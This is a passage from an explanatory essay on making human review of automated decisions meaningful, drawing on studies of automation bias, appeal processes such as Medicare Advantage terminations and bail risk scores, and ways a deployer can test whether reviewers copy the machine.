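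| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave nearly 50% fewer correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong, so the reviewer in the invented example is plausible.

A much larger field experiment suggests the opposite. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective US university that showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. They built two similarly accurate models, which gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. Across 19,545 applications, a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even where the models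 disagreed substantially.

The officers' situation may explain much of the difference. They had essays, recommendation letters and the applicant's background to consider, and the university did not use the score as a threshold. The experiment compared one score with another rather than with no score, and it did not test whether the officers' decisions were good. A bank employee who reopens a refusal gets a much stronger signal than a score of 4 out of 10, because the bank has already refused the application.

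*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports the view that the setting matters. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. This should only somewhat reassure a deployer with experienced staff, because the radiologists were experts too.

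Effort and attitude also affect how many mistakes reviewers catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections and let more mistakes through. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference.

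*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) had participants commit to an answer before they saw an AI recommendation. It compared members of the public with people at the US Military Academy and recorded automation bias in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates are far lower than the radiologists' results would suggest. Committing first may have helped, but the two studies' tasks and counting methods differed too much to be sure.

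Outside the laboratory, reviewers sometimes make better decisions than a score would and sometimes make worse ones. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which child welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. After Kentucky tied recommended bail conditions to risk scores, judges imposed harsher conditions than recommended more often on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants.

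### What makes a second decision independent

These results suggest five conditions for a second decision that is more than a copy of the first.

The reviewer should not see the score until they have reached their own view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known remedies for automation bias. The name of the person who first refused the loan should stay hidden too. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether they thought it came from a person or an AI system. Hiding the score is not enough if the reviewer handles only appeals, because they can tell that every application was refused. A bank could mix in approved applications. After writing down a decision, the reviewer can look at the score and consider whether they missed something.

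The reviewer also needs evidence that the model did not have. A person who sees only the same 20 numbers is unlikely to beat a model trained on them. *Man and machine* (2026) describes research on judges who outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, seemingly by using facts such as aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's advice. The evidence is that a model given these facts predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately, but did not improve at predicting the weaker judges' decisions. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends that people always have the right to present relevant factors that an automated process left out.

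A reviewer's good judgement helps only if the reviewer has the authority to reverse the decision. The Appeals Centre's decisions do not bind platforms, and RTÉ reports that the centre knows of only a "handful of cases" in which platforms complied when it said that harmful content should come down. A reversal also has to last. *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) describes patients who won an appeal against the end of their nursing facility cover and received a new termination notice within days. One patient received 12 such notices. Across these repeat appeals, the outside reviewer disagreed with the insurer 77% of the time. Lipschutz's organisation wants a ban on new notices for at least 14 days after a patient wins. For the loan applicant's reversal to last, the bank must also stop the stranger's payment from returning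 with the credit agency's next update.

Time is the easiest condition to check. An employee who must review 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is barely enough to read the new evidence. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people follow an AI suggestion more closely when they have less time to decide.

Finally, the reviewer should have to give written reasons for agreeing with the machine as well as for disagreeing. The emissions experiment suggests that it is a mistake to require reasons only when an employee overrides the system, as many organisations would naturally do, because people correct less when correcting means extra work.

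A deployer can test whether its reviewers meet the standard. It could plant wrong refusals among the appeals and show the score to half of the reviewers:

copying effect = share corrected without the score − share corrected with it

If reviewers corrected 80% of the planted mistakes without the score and 40% with it, seeing the score would have lowered the correction rate by 40 percentage points. A high rate of agreement with the machine is much weaker evidence that the score influences reviewers, since the machine may be right most of the time.

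### Fixing one case and leaving the rule

An appeal can correct one refusal without changing the rule that caused it. If the credit agency matches payments to people by name alone, the loan applicant's appeal removes one wrong entry, but everyone else who shares a name with a bad payer is still at risk. Court remedies have the same weakness because they generally concern individuals rather than groups, as Verfassungsblog notes.

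Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) reply that individual challenges can be valuable for discovering systemic errors. This is true if someone is required to look for patterns across them. When an appeal exposes a faulty matching rule, the bank should have to find every other application the rule affected and run it again without waiting for complaints. Appeals Centre Europe already publishes its results by type of complaint. It disagreed with the platform in 70% of the cases it reviewed where the platform had left up content reported as hate speech.

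Some patterns appear only in an audit of all patients' data. HHS OIG found that insurers denied skilled nursing care to 40% of the nursing home residents for whom it was requested, compared with 11% of other patients. A resident who won an appeal would not have learned this from it. The difference does not prove unfair treatment, because the two groups have different needs, but it shows a regulator where to investigate. HHS OIG has asked the agency that runs Medicare to regularly collect data on every request, including which contractor handled it.

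Group claims can force a change of policy, but they are slow and uncertain. The court in the nH Predict case has not yet certified a class, more than two years after the case began. Brill (2026) reports in *UnitedHealth Customers Denied Class Cert. In PrEP Suit* that in March 2026 a judge in Minnesota refused to let two customers represent thousands of others in a different dispute with a UnitedHealth company.

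### Who pays for a second decision

Review takes up the deployer's staff time, but it can be a far greater burden on the person. Lipschutz describes an 82-year-old woman, Mrs S, who broke her leg and received her first termination notice after seven days in a nursing facility. She appealed six times in about six weeks, spending an estimated 20 hours a week on calls and medical records while she was supposed to be recovering. After the last denial, she gave up and left. Her wounds worsened, and she lost the leg. One case can't establish how common such cases are, but it illustrates why a low appeal rate is poor evidence that people are satisfied.

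A deployer can keep costs down by starting with the cheapest form of review. Rerunning the model on corrected data settles a simple error in seconds, and the bank needs an employee only if the new score is still too low or the applicant has new evidence. The bank can then reserve outside review for cases in which it stands by its refusal. Sending those cases to outside review automatically, as Medicare Advantage insurers must, would cost more than waiting for people to ask, but it would also reach those who are too ill, busy or discouraged to appeal again.

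### The reviewer's mind is opaque too

Human reviewers, like language models, may leave out of their explanations what influenced their decisions. The Kentucky judges presumably did not write that they were treating Black defendants more harshly. If the objection to a model is that it is opaque, it might seem odd to respond by having a person review its decisions.

A second decision is useful even if the reviewer is not transparent, because the reviewer can look at different evidence and is likely to make different mistakes. A deployer can also test reviewers from the outside, by giving the same file to two of them or by comparing how often they reverse refusals for different groups. Researchers found the pattern in Kentucky by comparing groups in this way.

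Written reasons help even when they don't fully explain the decision, provided they refer to evidence. If a reviewer upholds a refusal because the applicant's bank statements cover only two of the ten years of rent payments, the applicant can send statements for the other eight, whereas a reason like "overall risk" gives them nothing specific to respond to.
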